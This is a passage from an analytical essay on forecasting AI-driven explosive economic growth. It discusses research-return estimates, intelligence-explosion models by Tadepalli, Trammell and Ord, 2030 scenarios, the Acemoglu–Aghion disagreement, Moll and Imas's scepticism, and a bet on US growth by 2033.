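Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive and says he relies on it less for that reason. But he imagines two economists arguing in 1600 about whether growth could ever reach 3%. One says that growth has already risen tenfold. The other, who would have been wrong, replies that it has risen by only 0.3 points and that 3% growth would be crazy because the economy would double every 25 years. Davidson also suggests counting only ancient growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which prevents anyone from starting at zero.

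The example is a good reply to anyone who calls 30% growth impossible. It is less useful for deciding how likely 30% is, because Davidson chose a date after which growth rose. Over the two thousand years before 1965, the population growth rate rose from under 0.1% to about 2%. An economist making the same argument in 1965 would have warned against ruling out 20%, but the rate then fell.

Each scale fits a particular idea of how growth works. If growth depends on the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model, growth rates multiply as the economy multiplies, and ratios are the natural measure. If faster growth comes from separate improvements that each add a little, differences make more sense. So choosing a scale can't replace a judgement about what causes growth. But Jones's measure does show how much of the change is still to come. The rise from 3% to 30% would be nine times as large, in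 percentage points, as all the previous rises combined.

### Which record should be the default

The reviewer who compared the economy to his growing daughter thought Davidson had chosen the wrong null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until there is good evidence against it. He read Davidson as starting from acceleration and asking what might stop it. He would have started from the 1% to 4% growth the world has seen since about 1850 and asked Davidson to show why that should change. He argued that theories of modern growth describe plausible mechanisms, whereas extending a curve involves no theory.

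Davidson replied that he had meant to present recent steady growth and long-run acceleration as equal alternatives. The reviewer agreed that an explosion can't be dismissed just because nobody has seen one. He wrote that someone reasoning that way in 1750 would have predicted zero growth.

The example of the child supports the reviewer's preference for mechanisms over trends, but it also suggests that neither long-run acceleration nor recent steady growth is a reliable guide to future growth. An infant's growth rate is a poor guide to adult weight, and an adult's weight may not stay steady if their hormones change. AI that replaced workers would be a similar change to the economy.

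A forecaster therefore needs two priors, one for growth with AI that can replace workers and one for growth without it. Without such AI, the obvious starting point is growth near or below 2% a year per person, especially as population growth is slowing. With it, the long-run record becomes more relevant, because more output would again lead to more labour. Most of the disagreement about the unconditional forecast is about whether and when AI will be able to replace workers, which cannot be determined from either the recent or the long-run record.

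Under Davidson's ignorance story, someone who rejects all the theories still shouldn't rule out another rise in growth. To turn that into a probability, suppose this person knows only that steady growth has lasted 156 years, and has no idea how long such periods usually last. A common rule for this situation puts the chance that it lasts another 74 years, until 2100, at 156/(156 + 74), or 68%, which leaves a 32% chance that it ends by then.

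But steady growth could end in stagnation or collapse as well as acceleration. Roodman himself says that the world economy might implode if it destroyed something it depends on, such as natural resources. If half of the possible endings are accelerations, the chance of explosive growth is about 3% if a fifth of those accelerations reach 30% growth, and about 13% if four fifths do. Without a theory, we have no reason to prefer either fraction. The story is therefore a good reason to reject a chance as low as one in a million, but it cannot by itself justify one above 10%.

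### What forecasters believed before and after arguing

People's starting points differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%. The 15% threshold is half the usual one for explosive growth, and a rebound from a disaster would also count.

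The organisers then tried to bring the two groups closer to agreement. Participants read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the experts' median was still 25%.

The institute followed up with a smaller study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, each spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

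Matt Clancy, who took the sceptical side in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, describes these studies in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). He thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to justify changing anyone's mind much, so people keep their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI. His example is Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which growth explodes under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others, so readers can keep the view they already had.

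To move the superforecasters from 2.5% to the experts' 25%, a piece of evidence would have to be 13 times as likely to appear if fast growth were coming as it would be otherwise. An argument with a one-in-three chance of being decisive is much weaker than that. Even evidence that is three times as likely, which would be strong by the standards of this debate, would raise the superforecasters' estimate only to about 7%, and the experts' to 50%.

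Starting beliefs are probably not the whole explanation, though, because the two groups also seem to have read the evidence differently. If they had agreed about how strong the arguments were, both should have moved in the same direction. The superforecasters roughly halved their odds, and the same change would have taken the experts from 25% to about 14%. These figures are group medians, so the comparison is rough.

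People may also have kept their views because they had heard the arguments before. Someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change their mind on hearing it again, however strong it is. Clancy admits that his explanation is partly circular, since he judges the strength of an argument by whether it persuades. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful. It traces the gap between economic forecasts for the next decade to three specific assumptions and argues that we can already test each one's predictions.

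In 2026, the institute asked about a nearer date, the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80% of each group surveyed thought the world would change little by then. The question was not about GDP. In a separate analysis, the institute gave reasons growth might stay modest even as AI improves, including uneven adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that electricity and computers took to affect measured productivity.

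We can infer little about 2100 from this agreement about 2030. Even the 80% range from Roodman's model, one of the most aggressive extrapolations, doesn't begin until 2034. Waiting longer wouldn't settle much either. If an AI expert sees a 25% chance of a year of very fast growth by 2100, and the first such year is equally likely to be any year until then, ten more years of ordinary growth should lower that estimate only to about 22%.

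## Whether automated research can outrun the rising difficulty of finding ideas

Research returns, r, describe how much technology improves when people put more effort into research. Forecasters disagree about r, but they can measure it. If machines did nearly all the work in the economy, growth would accelerate when α + r is above 1, so even a low r could be enough. If AI research runs on a fixed stock of chips, there are no extra machines to help, so α is zero and progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

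### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Growth economists take most of their estimates of r from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. It counts researchers by dividing spending on research by the wage of highly educated workers, so a laboratory that buys more equipment counts as having more researchers. In the United States, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s while technology has grown no faster, so research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

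They calculate r from these figures by setting λ to 1. Technology growth per researcher is then A^(−β), which falls by β% when technology improves by 1%. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology improved by about 1.6% a year, so β is about 3.1 and r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

Research productivity can fall quickly even when r is high. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips has fallen by nearly 7% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, but the number of transistors rose by about 35% a year over the same period. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, so r is 5. Added research effort therefore produced far more progress in chips than elsewhere.

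The next table compares Bloom and colleagues' estimates with other researchers' estimates for AI software, collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Field | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | about 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.22, depending on the measure |
| US economy | 0.32 | |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4 to 3.6 and 0.73 to 2.09 |
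| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer chips | 5 | |

The estimates of r for AI software are several times the figure for the whole economy, and most of their ranges include 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which would put r above 1.

### Why r may change when research effort jumps

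All these estimates come from periods when research effort rose fairly steadily, and only the ratio λ/β can be estimated from steady growth, not λ and β separately. For the US economy, a λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 fits the record as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.55. If research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, technology would end up about 4.4 times as advanced in both cases, but it would initially grow 100 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

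The research equation also assumes that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. Philip Trammell doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that, unlike two factories making the same product, two research teams making the same discovery produce no more than one team would. A larger research workforce therefore needs ways to divide the work and to share and combine results, which he calls "parallelization technology." He expects whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, to limit the pace of research.

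Growth after automation then depends on how quickly coordination improves. If coordination keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers grows, growth explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

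Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held research back more than poor coordination has, so we can learn little from history about how much coordination limits research. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion in AI software on a fixed supply of chips, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Some experiments also have steps that must be done in order, so extra chips allow more of them to run at once but don't make each one faster.

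### A network of research sectors

A single r for the whole economy hides differences between sectors such as chips and corn. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives each sector its own research equation and lets progress in one sector help the others. Better software and chips increase the supply of AI labour, which produces goods and does research in every sector. Higher output also pays for more chips. Davidson, who also wrote the 2021 report, and his co-authors call growth explosive if it is super-exponential, meaning that its rate keeps rising, whether or not it reaches 30% a year.

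Growth is explosive in their model if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. They build a matrix of how strongly each stock, such as software or chips, speeds up the growth of every other stock. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

A simplified version of the model can be worked out by hand. The supply of AI labour equals the number of chips, times the quality of each chip, times the efficiency of the software. Suppose that AI has taken over a fraction f of the tasks that people do in every sector, that labour earns 60% of income, and that r is 5 for chips, 1 for software and 0.32 for all other technology. If AI labour is 1% higher at every date, every sector has f% more labour, with these long-run effects:

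| Where AI does a fraction f of the tasks | Result | Further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research | Better chips | 5f% |
| Software research | More efficient software | f% |
| Production of goods | Higher output, which buys more chips | f% |
| All other research | Higher output, which buys more chips | 0.53f% |
| Total | | 7.53f% |

(In the third row, f% more labour raises output by 0.6f% directly, and the extra investment that follows brings the total to f%.) Growth accelerates if the further rise is larger than the original 1%, so f must exceed 1/7.53, or about 13%.

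Davidson and his co-authors get the same threshold from their own calibration. Their column summarising the result, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, adds that automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double the economy's steady growth rate. They also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work elsewhere, and find that output becomes infinite within six years.

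Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total in the table. In this simplified version, automating a task in chip research has five times the effect of automating one in goods production. (The column gives a ratio of about ten, which is closer to the ratio between chip research and research outside computing.) The threshold therefore depends heavily on the r for chips. If that r were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13% to 20%. The r for software matters much less, since any value between 0.5 and 2 leaves the threshold between 12% and 14%.

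So the low threshold depends on chips continuing to improve as they did under Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. If chip research were close to a physical limit, the threshold would be much higher, no matter how good AI became at writing software.

### If tasks are complements

The 13% threshold also relies on a Cobb-Douglas combination of tasks, which rules out weak links. If tasks are instead complements, with σ = 0.5, and AI does 13% of them at no cost, the economy's effective labour can rise by at most 32% under the surge formula, so a growth explosion would end almost immediately.

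The Cobb-Douglas assumption fits past automation poorly. It implies that capital's share of income rises as fast as the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' share of tasks in American private business has more than doubled since 1950, but capital's share of income has risen only a little. The 13% is therefore better read as a lower limit on the amount of automation an explosion would require than as a forecast of when one would start.

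Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks would make AI-driven growth trail off, but they show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. As in the disagreement over weak links, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks.

### How fast AI would have to take over research

Tadepalli works out the required speed for AI research itself. He holds the number of human researchers and chips fixed and treats research tasks as complements. AI can improve in two ways. Its efficiency rises when a chip does more work on tasks that AI already performs, and its capability rises when AI can perform tasks that only people could do before. Progress accelerates without end only if

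λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When AI technology advances by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ%. The left-hand side of the first condition is r for efficiency. The second has the same form, but divides by 1−σ to account for how easily other tasks can make up for the ones left to people.

Gains in AI efficiency and gains in AI capability can't substitute for each other. Efficiency gains alone keep increasing the number of AI researchers, but the people who do the remaining tasks still limit the pace of research. If AI only becomes more capable, a fixed number of AI researchers must be divided among more and more tasks.

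Tadepalli estimates the first return by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at the leading AI companies, which gives 1.07. His range is 0.45 to 2.52, so the return could be above or below 1.

The second estimate takes more steps because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of the longest software and research tasks that AI completes half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's collection, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take on 60% of the work that people still do. He attributes 46% of the progress to software and the rest to more computing power. This gives a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

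On these figures, better software alone would cut the share of AI research left to people by about 69% a year. Jones and Tonetti's rate for American business is 1.7%. AI research may well be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, but a gap this large suggests the method misses something. It assumes AI can do any research task that is short enough, but a short task may still be hard if nobody can easily check the answer, as when a researcher chooses which experiment to run next. The second condition is probably harder to meet than 3.45 suggests.

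Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws.

His model also leaves out some things that would make an explosion more likely. In the model, AI that became better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient, and some task always remains for people.

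### From AI research to the whole economy

If both of Tadepalli's conditions held, AI software would improve ever faster, but GWP growth might not speed up. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, if software became a thousand times as efficient while AI did 5% of the labour tasks in producing goods, output would rise by 23% at first and by about 41% once investment had caught up. Spread over five years, the 41% gain is extra growth of 7% a year. The gain would be smaller if tasks were complementary. It would be much larger if the same progress let AI take over more of the economy's work.

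It is uncertain whether automated research can outrun the rising difficulty of finding ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in most jobs. A program can check within minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI gets much more practice at improving algorithms than at work whose quality is slow or difficult to judge. AI research could therefore accelerate while the abilities that most employers need improve at an ordinary pace.

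Cunningham and his co-authors' condition for broad abilities to accelerate adds one term to their condition for software. Suppose the feedback in AI research adds up to 1.2, above the threshold of 1. If each 1% improvement in software also reduced by 0.3% the extent to which further improvements carry over to other work, the added term would be −0.3. The sum for broad abilities would then be 0.9, and they would not accelerate. Nobody has measured this term for ordinary jobs. Cunningham and his co-authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

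Useful AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips. Forethought estimates a probability of about 50% that the feedback through software could sustain an acceleration by itself, 65% for the feedback through better chip designs, and 80% for the feedback through making more chips. The last is the most likely to be strong enough, but it would probably take longest because it requires building factories.

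### How long each round takes

Most of these models treat progress as continuous, so every improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an AI company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much difference this delay makes.

Suppose an AI system's ability, A, starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A² a year. If the feedback is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If each round of improvement instead takes a year, A rises to 2 after the first year, then to 6, 42 and 1,806 in the next three. A still grows far faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite.

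Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proves that ability becomes infinite at a definite date only if the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity and the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on meet the second condition, because they add up to four years. But if the second, third and fourth rounds take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time is infinite, and no gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity.

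He considers it very unlikely that anyone could shorten the rounds without limit. But even if the rounds shrank from two years to three months and stayed there, ability would still rise sixteenfold every year if it doubled in each round. So the argument doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration, but it casts doubt on results such as the simulated singularity within six years, which would need the final rounds to be almost instantaneous.

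Ord also notes that if A measures only efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. AI companies could choose to make their systems smarter instead, so he regards such models as something of a lower bound.

### What current measurements show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor unaided. Cunningham and his co-authors collect measurements of how far this automation has gone. The table shows which part of the calculation each measurement helps to estimate.

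| Measurement | Finding | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to train a model of given ability | Falls to between a third and a tenth each year | Progress, the top of the ratio r |
| Staff at leading AI companies | Doubles or triples each year | Research effort, the bottom of the ratio r |
| World stock of AI chips | Grows 3.3-fold each year | Research effort, if chips count as effort |
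| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding | Rose 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | How much research effort AI supplies |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report from AI | About fourfold | How much better AI adds to research effort |
| Productivity gain in a survey of technical workers | 1.4-fold to twofold | How much better AI adds to research effort |
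| Contest between AI and people over research decisions | AI better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | How quickly the share left to people shrinks |

The value of r depends on what counts as research effort. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and staff numbers grow 2.4-fold, r is about 1.3. If chips rather than researchers limit research, the growth of the chip stock is the better measure, and r is about 0.9. With the highest estimate of progress, a tenfold efficiency gain each year, r is well above 1 by either measure.

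Cunningham and colleagues assume that r is 1 and ask how much each improvement in AI must help researchers for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure AI ability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

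To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. The older model scored 16 points lower. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff report is accurate, each point has added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, but that conclusion depends on r. If r were 1.89, the estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to between 8% and 9%, and the fourfold gain would just exceed it. But they think the staff's figure is very likely too high. With the twofold gain at the top of the other survey, each point adds only about 4%. People also tend to report gains on their own tasks, which are only part of what research requires.

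An average over 16 points may hide a recent increase, because later improvements seem to have helped researchers more than earlier ones. The hundredfold rise in OpenAI's internal use of AI for coding also suggests a recent increase. This greater use of AI will make r harder to estimate from now on, because staff counts will leave out a growing share of research effort. If AI companies' progress speeds up while their staff numbers grow at the old rate, r will appear to have risen even if ideas are no easier to find.

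### Measurements that would narrow r

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of his uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. He combines four estimates of that rate, which imply very different values of r:

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
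| Computing needed to train a language model | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in training that do not depend on the size of the model | 9% | 0.10 |

The first row is closest to what the model requires, because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. But it covers a small set of models over less than two years. The last row comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. Most of the gains it found, a factor of about 2,700 out of 6,930, came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. If most progress is of this kind, algorithms would have improved far less with a fixed stock of chips.

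Experiments also need chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, and he acknowledges this as one of its main limitations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists computing for experiments, along with training data, among the things that could slow progress.

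How much a shortage of experiments slows research depends on whether clever researchers can make up for it. Suppose that researchers and experiments are equally important, and that AI multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand while the chips for experiments stay the same. Research effort rises about 32-fold if the two combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, but only doubles if they are complements with an elasticity of substitution of one half. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing. Depending on the estimate, the two are anything from near-perfect complements to good substitutes, so the results don't show which outcome is more realistic.

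AI companies could find this out more directly. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI agents in place of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Cunningham and his co-authors also want the companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on the share spent running AI researchers.

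To test the limits of parallel work, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and measuring each group's progress over the same period. Because every group would start from the same point, ideas would be equally hard to find for all, and any difference in progress would come from the number of agents. This would isolate λ, which is not possible with the historical record. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the useful size of a group can grow.

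## What turns a possible explosion into a dated forecast

Growth models calculate a path for output from a given pace of automation, but forecasters have to supply that pace. Knowing r exactly would therefore not be enough to predict when growth will pass 30% a year.

Jones and Tonetti's rule shows how much the date depends on it. With σ at 0.3, output per worker grows by about 30% a year once machines take over 20% of the remaining human tasks each year. The average since 1950 is 1.7%. Suppose that this rate begins to climb in 2026:

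| Yearly increase in the rate of automation | Year in which growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 5% | 2077 |
| 10% | 2052 |
| 25% | 2037 |
| 50% | 2032 |

Every row uses the same equation, elasticity and threshold. In the version of their paper that Coey criticised, Jones and Tonetti assumed automation would stay near its old pace, so they found output only 4% higher by 2040.

### Three scenarios for 2030

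Korinek and colleagues assume a few numbers to describe AI, then calculate how AI matching those numbers would change the American economy by the start of 2030.

Three of the numbers matter most for output: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, how often people actually use AI for those tasks, and how much it saves each time. Multiplying the three together, and then by labour's share of income, gives the approximate gain in productivity. In the "substantial" scenario the sum is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a fall in the logarithm of cost, equivalent to a saving of 36%.)

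| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Calculated for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
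| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Records of how people in each occupation use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, suggest that AI affects about 14% of tasks. Korinek and colleagues assume that people use AI about 10% of the time for those tasks, because 18% of American firms used it in late 2025 but mostly for a small part of their work. Multiplying the two figures gives the starting point for the scenarios, in which AI was involved in about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. That share has to triple by 2030 to reach the modest scenario and rise 21-fold to reach the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

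The model adds to these assumptions by calculating how investment and incomes respond. In the extreme scenario, AI raises productivity by 13% but GDP by 32%, because cheaper machine work makes it worth building far more machines. Income from capital is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while total labour income hardly changes.

The extra machines are also the least convincing part of the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues start from an economy whose capital is worth three and a half years of GDP. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI, an addition worth about two years of GDP. Building that much in three and a half years would take roughly half of GDP every year, or more than $15 trillion a year in the United States, on top of ordinary investment. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the industry expects global AI investment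 to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030.

Falling computer prices would lower the cost, and foreign investors could pay part of it. But the model doesn't include decisions about how much to save, so it can't show whether people would lend that much. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. With a less generous assumption, the gain in GDP drops from 32% to 21%.

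Other omissions make the model's growth forecasts too low. The model assumes that AI can affect only management, professional, sales and office work, which employs 62% of American workers, that robots do not improve, and that research does not speed up automation. In the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, and any effect of AI improving AI has to be included in the assumed inputs. The model therefore cannot produce a singularity, and its forecasts stop in 2030.

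Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults to estimate the main inputs. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time. The researchers put all the answers through the same equations and got median growth of 5.3% in 2030, with the middle half of the results between 3% and 10%. The whole spread therefore comes from differences in what people believe about AI.

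### One formula and two forecasts

Professional economists also get very different results from one formula. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast nearly 7%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
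|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

They differ by a factor of three at most on any one input, but the formula multiplies the inputs, so the differences multiply too.

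Neither forecast is evidence against an explosion, because the formula behind both could not have predicted one. Even if AI did every task at no cost, the formula would limit the productivity gain to 57%, or 4.6% a year over a decade, using Aghion and Bunel's figure for labour's share. The formula adds up cost savings at today's spending shares, an approximation that works only for small changes. Korinek and colleagues use the same approximation to explain their results but solve the full equations to calculate them.

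AI Frontiers describes an even wider gap, between Acemoglu's forecast and scenarios by Korinek in which growth reaches 18% a year. Those scenarios assume AI that can soon do all human work, whereas Acemoglu assumes that less than 5% of the economy will be worth automating within ten years. These assumptions could produce the gap even if both economists used the same equations.

### Moll and Imas's case against an early explosion

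Moll and Imas are sceptics, but they accept that growth theory allows an explosion. They point out that a slight extension of Solow's model, in which machines replace workers, produces one at ordinary-looking parameter values. They object to the predicted date, and consider growth of 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than the 10% to 15% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested.

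Even their baseline would be remarkable. The American economy grew by 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and would double in size if it grew at that rate for 15 years. By Jones and Tonetti's rule, growth at that rate would require machines to take over roughly 3% of the remaining human tasks each year, nearly twice the average since 1950.

Moll and Imas recommend choosing a future income level first, then working out the growth rate it implies. Few people would guess that Americans will be ten times as rich in 15 years, which is what growth of 16.6% a year implies. The exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, but people's guesses about income levels also come from experience of slow growth. In 1979, hardly anyone in China would have guessed that its economy would grow more than thirtyfold by 2018, but it did, growing at 9.5% a year.

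Their main argument is that double-digit growth depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold.

A dated forecast of explosive growth requires automation to be fast and reach the whole economy. The best counterargument is that automation need not be complete. In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, growth can pass 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks, and the extreme scenario for 2030 reaches 15% with the same share. The required speed is still far above anything on record. For output per worker to grow by 10% a year, machines would have to take over 5% to 7% of the remaining human tasks each year, about three to four times the average since 1950. AI use so far is widespread but light. In a survey of 6,000 executives summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), about 70% of firms used AI, but executives spent an average of only 1.5 hours a week with it.

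People also have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards work that machines have not fully taken over. Some of that work is in "messy jobs", which Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues may survive even if AI can do most of their tasks. Some is in what Imas calls the relational sector, where customers care that a person does the work. His examples in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) include doctors who make house calls and tutors who know the children they teach. If half of all spending goes on things that improve by 1% a year, the other half has to improve by 19% a year for the economy to grow by 10%. If the slower-improving share rises to four fifths of spending, the rest has to improve by 46% a year.

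This shift would do more to shorten a period of fast growth than to prevent one from starting. In the extreme scenario, AI does no manual or personal work, and the wages of people who do such work are a third higher than they would have been without AI. The scenario therefore already includes much of the effect that Moll and Imas describe, and growth still reaches 15%.

Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. If nearly all the gains go to people who own capital, and they save most of the money, firms could have too few customers. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model, so their results do not show whether this would happen. Investment could supply some of the demand, since much of the extra output in an AI boom would be chips, power stations and data centres, but firms would not keep building for long without customers. Governments could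 also move money to people who would spend it. In the extreme scenario, restoring the lost income of workers in cognitive jobs would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, and a transfer that large has no precedent as a response to new technology.

The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value. A single attack that cost 3% of a year's output would lower growth only once. The damage would have to keep growing with the economy to hold growth below 10% year after year. The risk of such attacks is a good reason to widen the range of any forecast, but a weaker reason to expect growth of 4% to 5%.

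Finally, Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires explosive technological progress, with AI automating research. This is the hardest of the five to defend as a requirement. Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% growth from cheap AI workers while holding technology constant, and Moll and Imas attribute their own textbook explosion to capital replacing labour. Automated research could still matter indirectly, because AI would have to improve quickly to take over so much work by 2030.

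The chance that all four remaining conditions hold depends on whether they have a common cause. If each has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 24%. If very capable AI would bring about all four at once, the chance could be as high as 70%. Double-digit growth within ten years still looks unlikely, mainly because automation would have to speed up so much, but calling it "extremely unlikely" is harder to justify.

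### A bet on 2033

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and four others agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the peak as the baseline means that a rebound from a recession does not count. AI systems do not count as people in the per-person figure.

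The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At these odds, the fast-growth side profits on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

Five people agreed on the 20% and none of them had to believe it, so it is not a market forecast. The fast-growth side might also want a chance well above 20% before accepting, because an extra dollar would be worth less to them in an economy that had just become much richer. The terms do adjust payments for inflation, and nobody has to set money aside in the meantime.

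Under the extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win the bet by about 2030, so the bet is a fair test of forecasts of very fast growth in the next few years. It is a poor test of Moll and Imas's full claim, because Moll would still win if growth were 12% in 2032 or first passed 15% in 2038, and either outcome would contradict their article. The 15% threshold is also only half the usual one for explosive growth.

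### Nordhaus's warning signs

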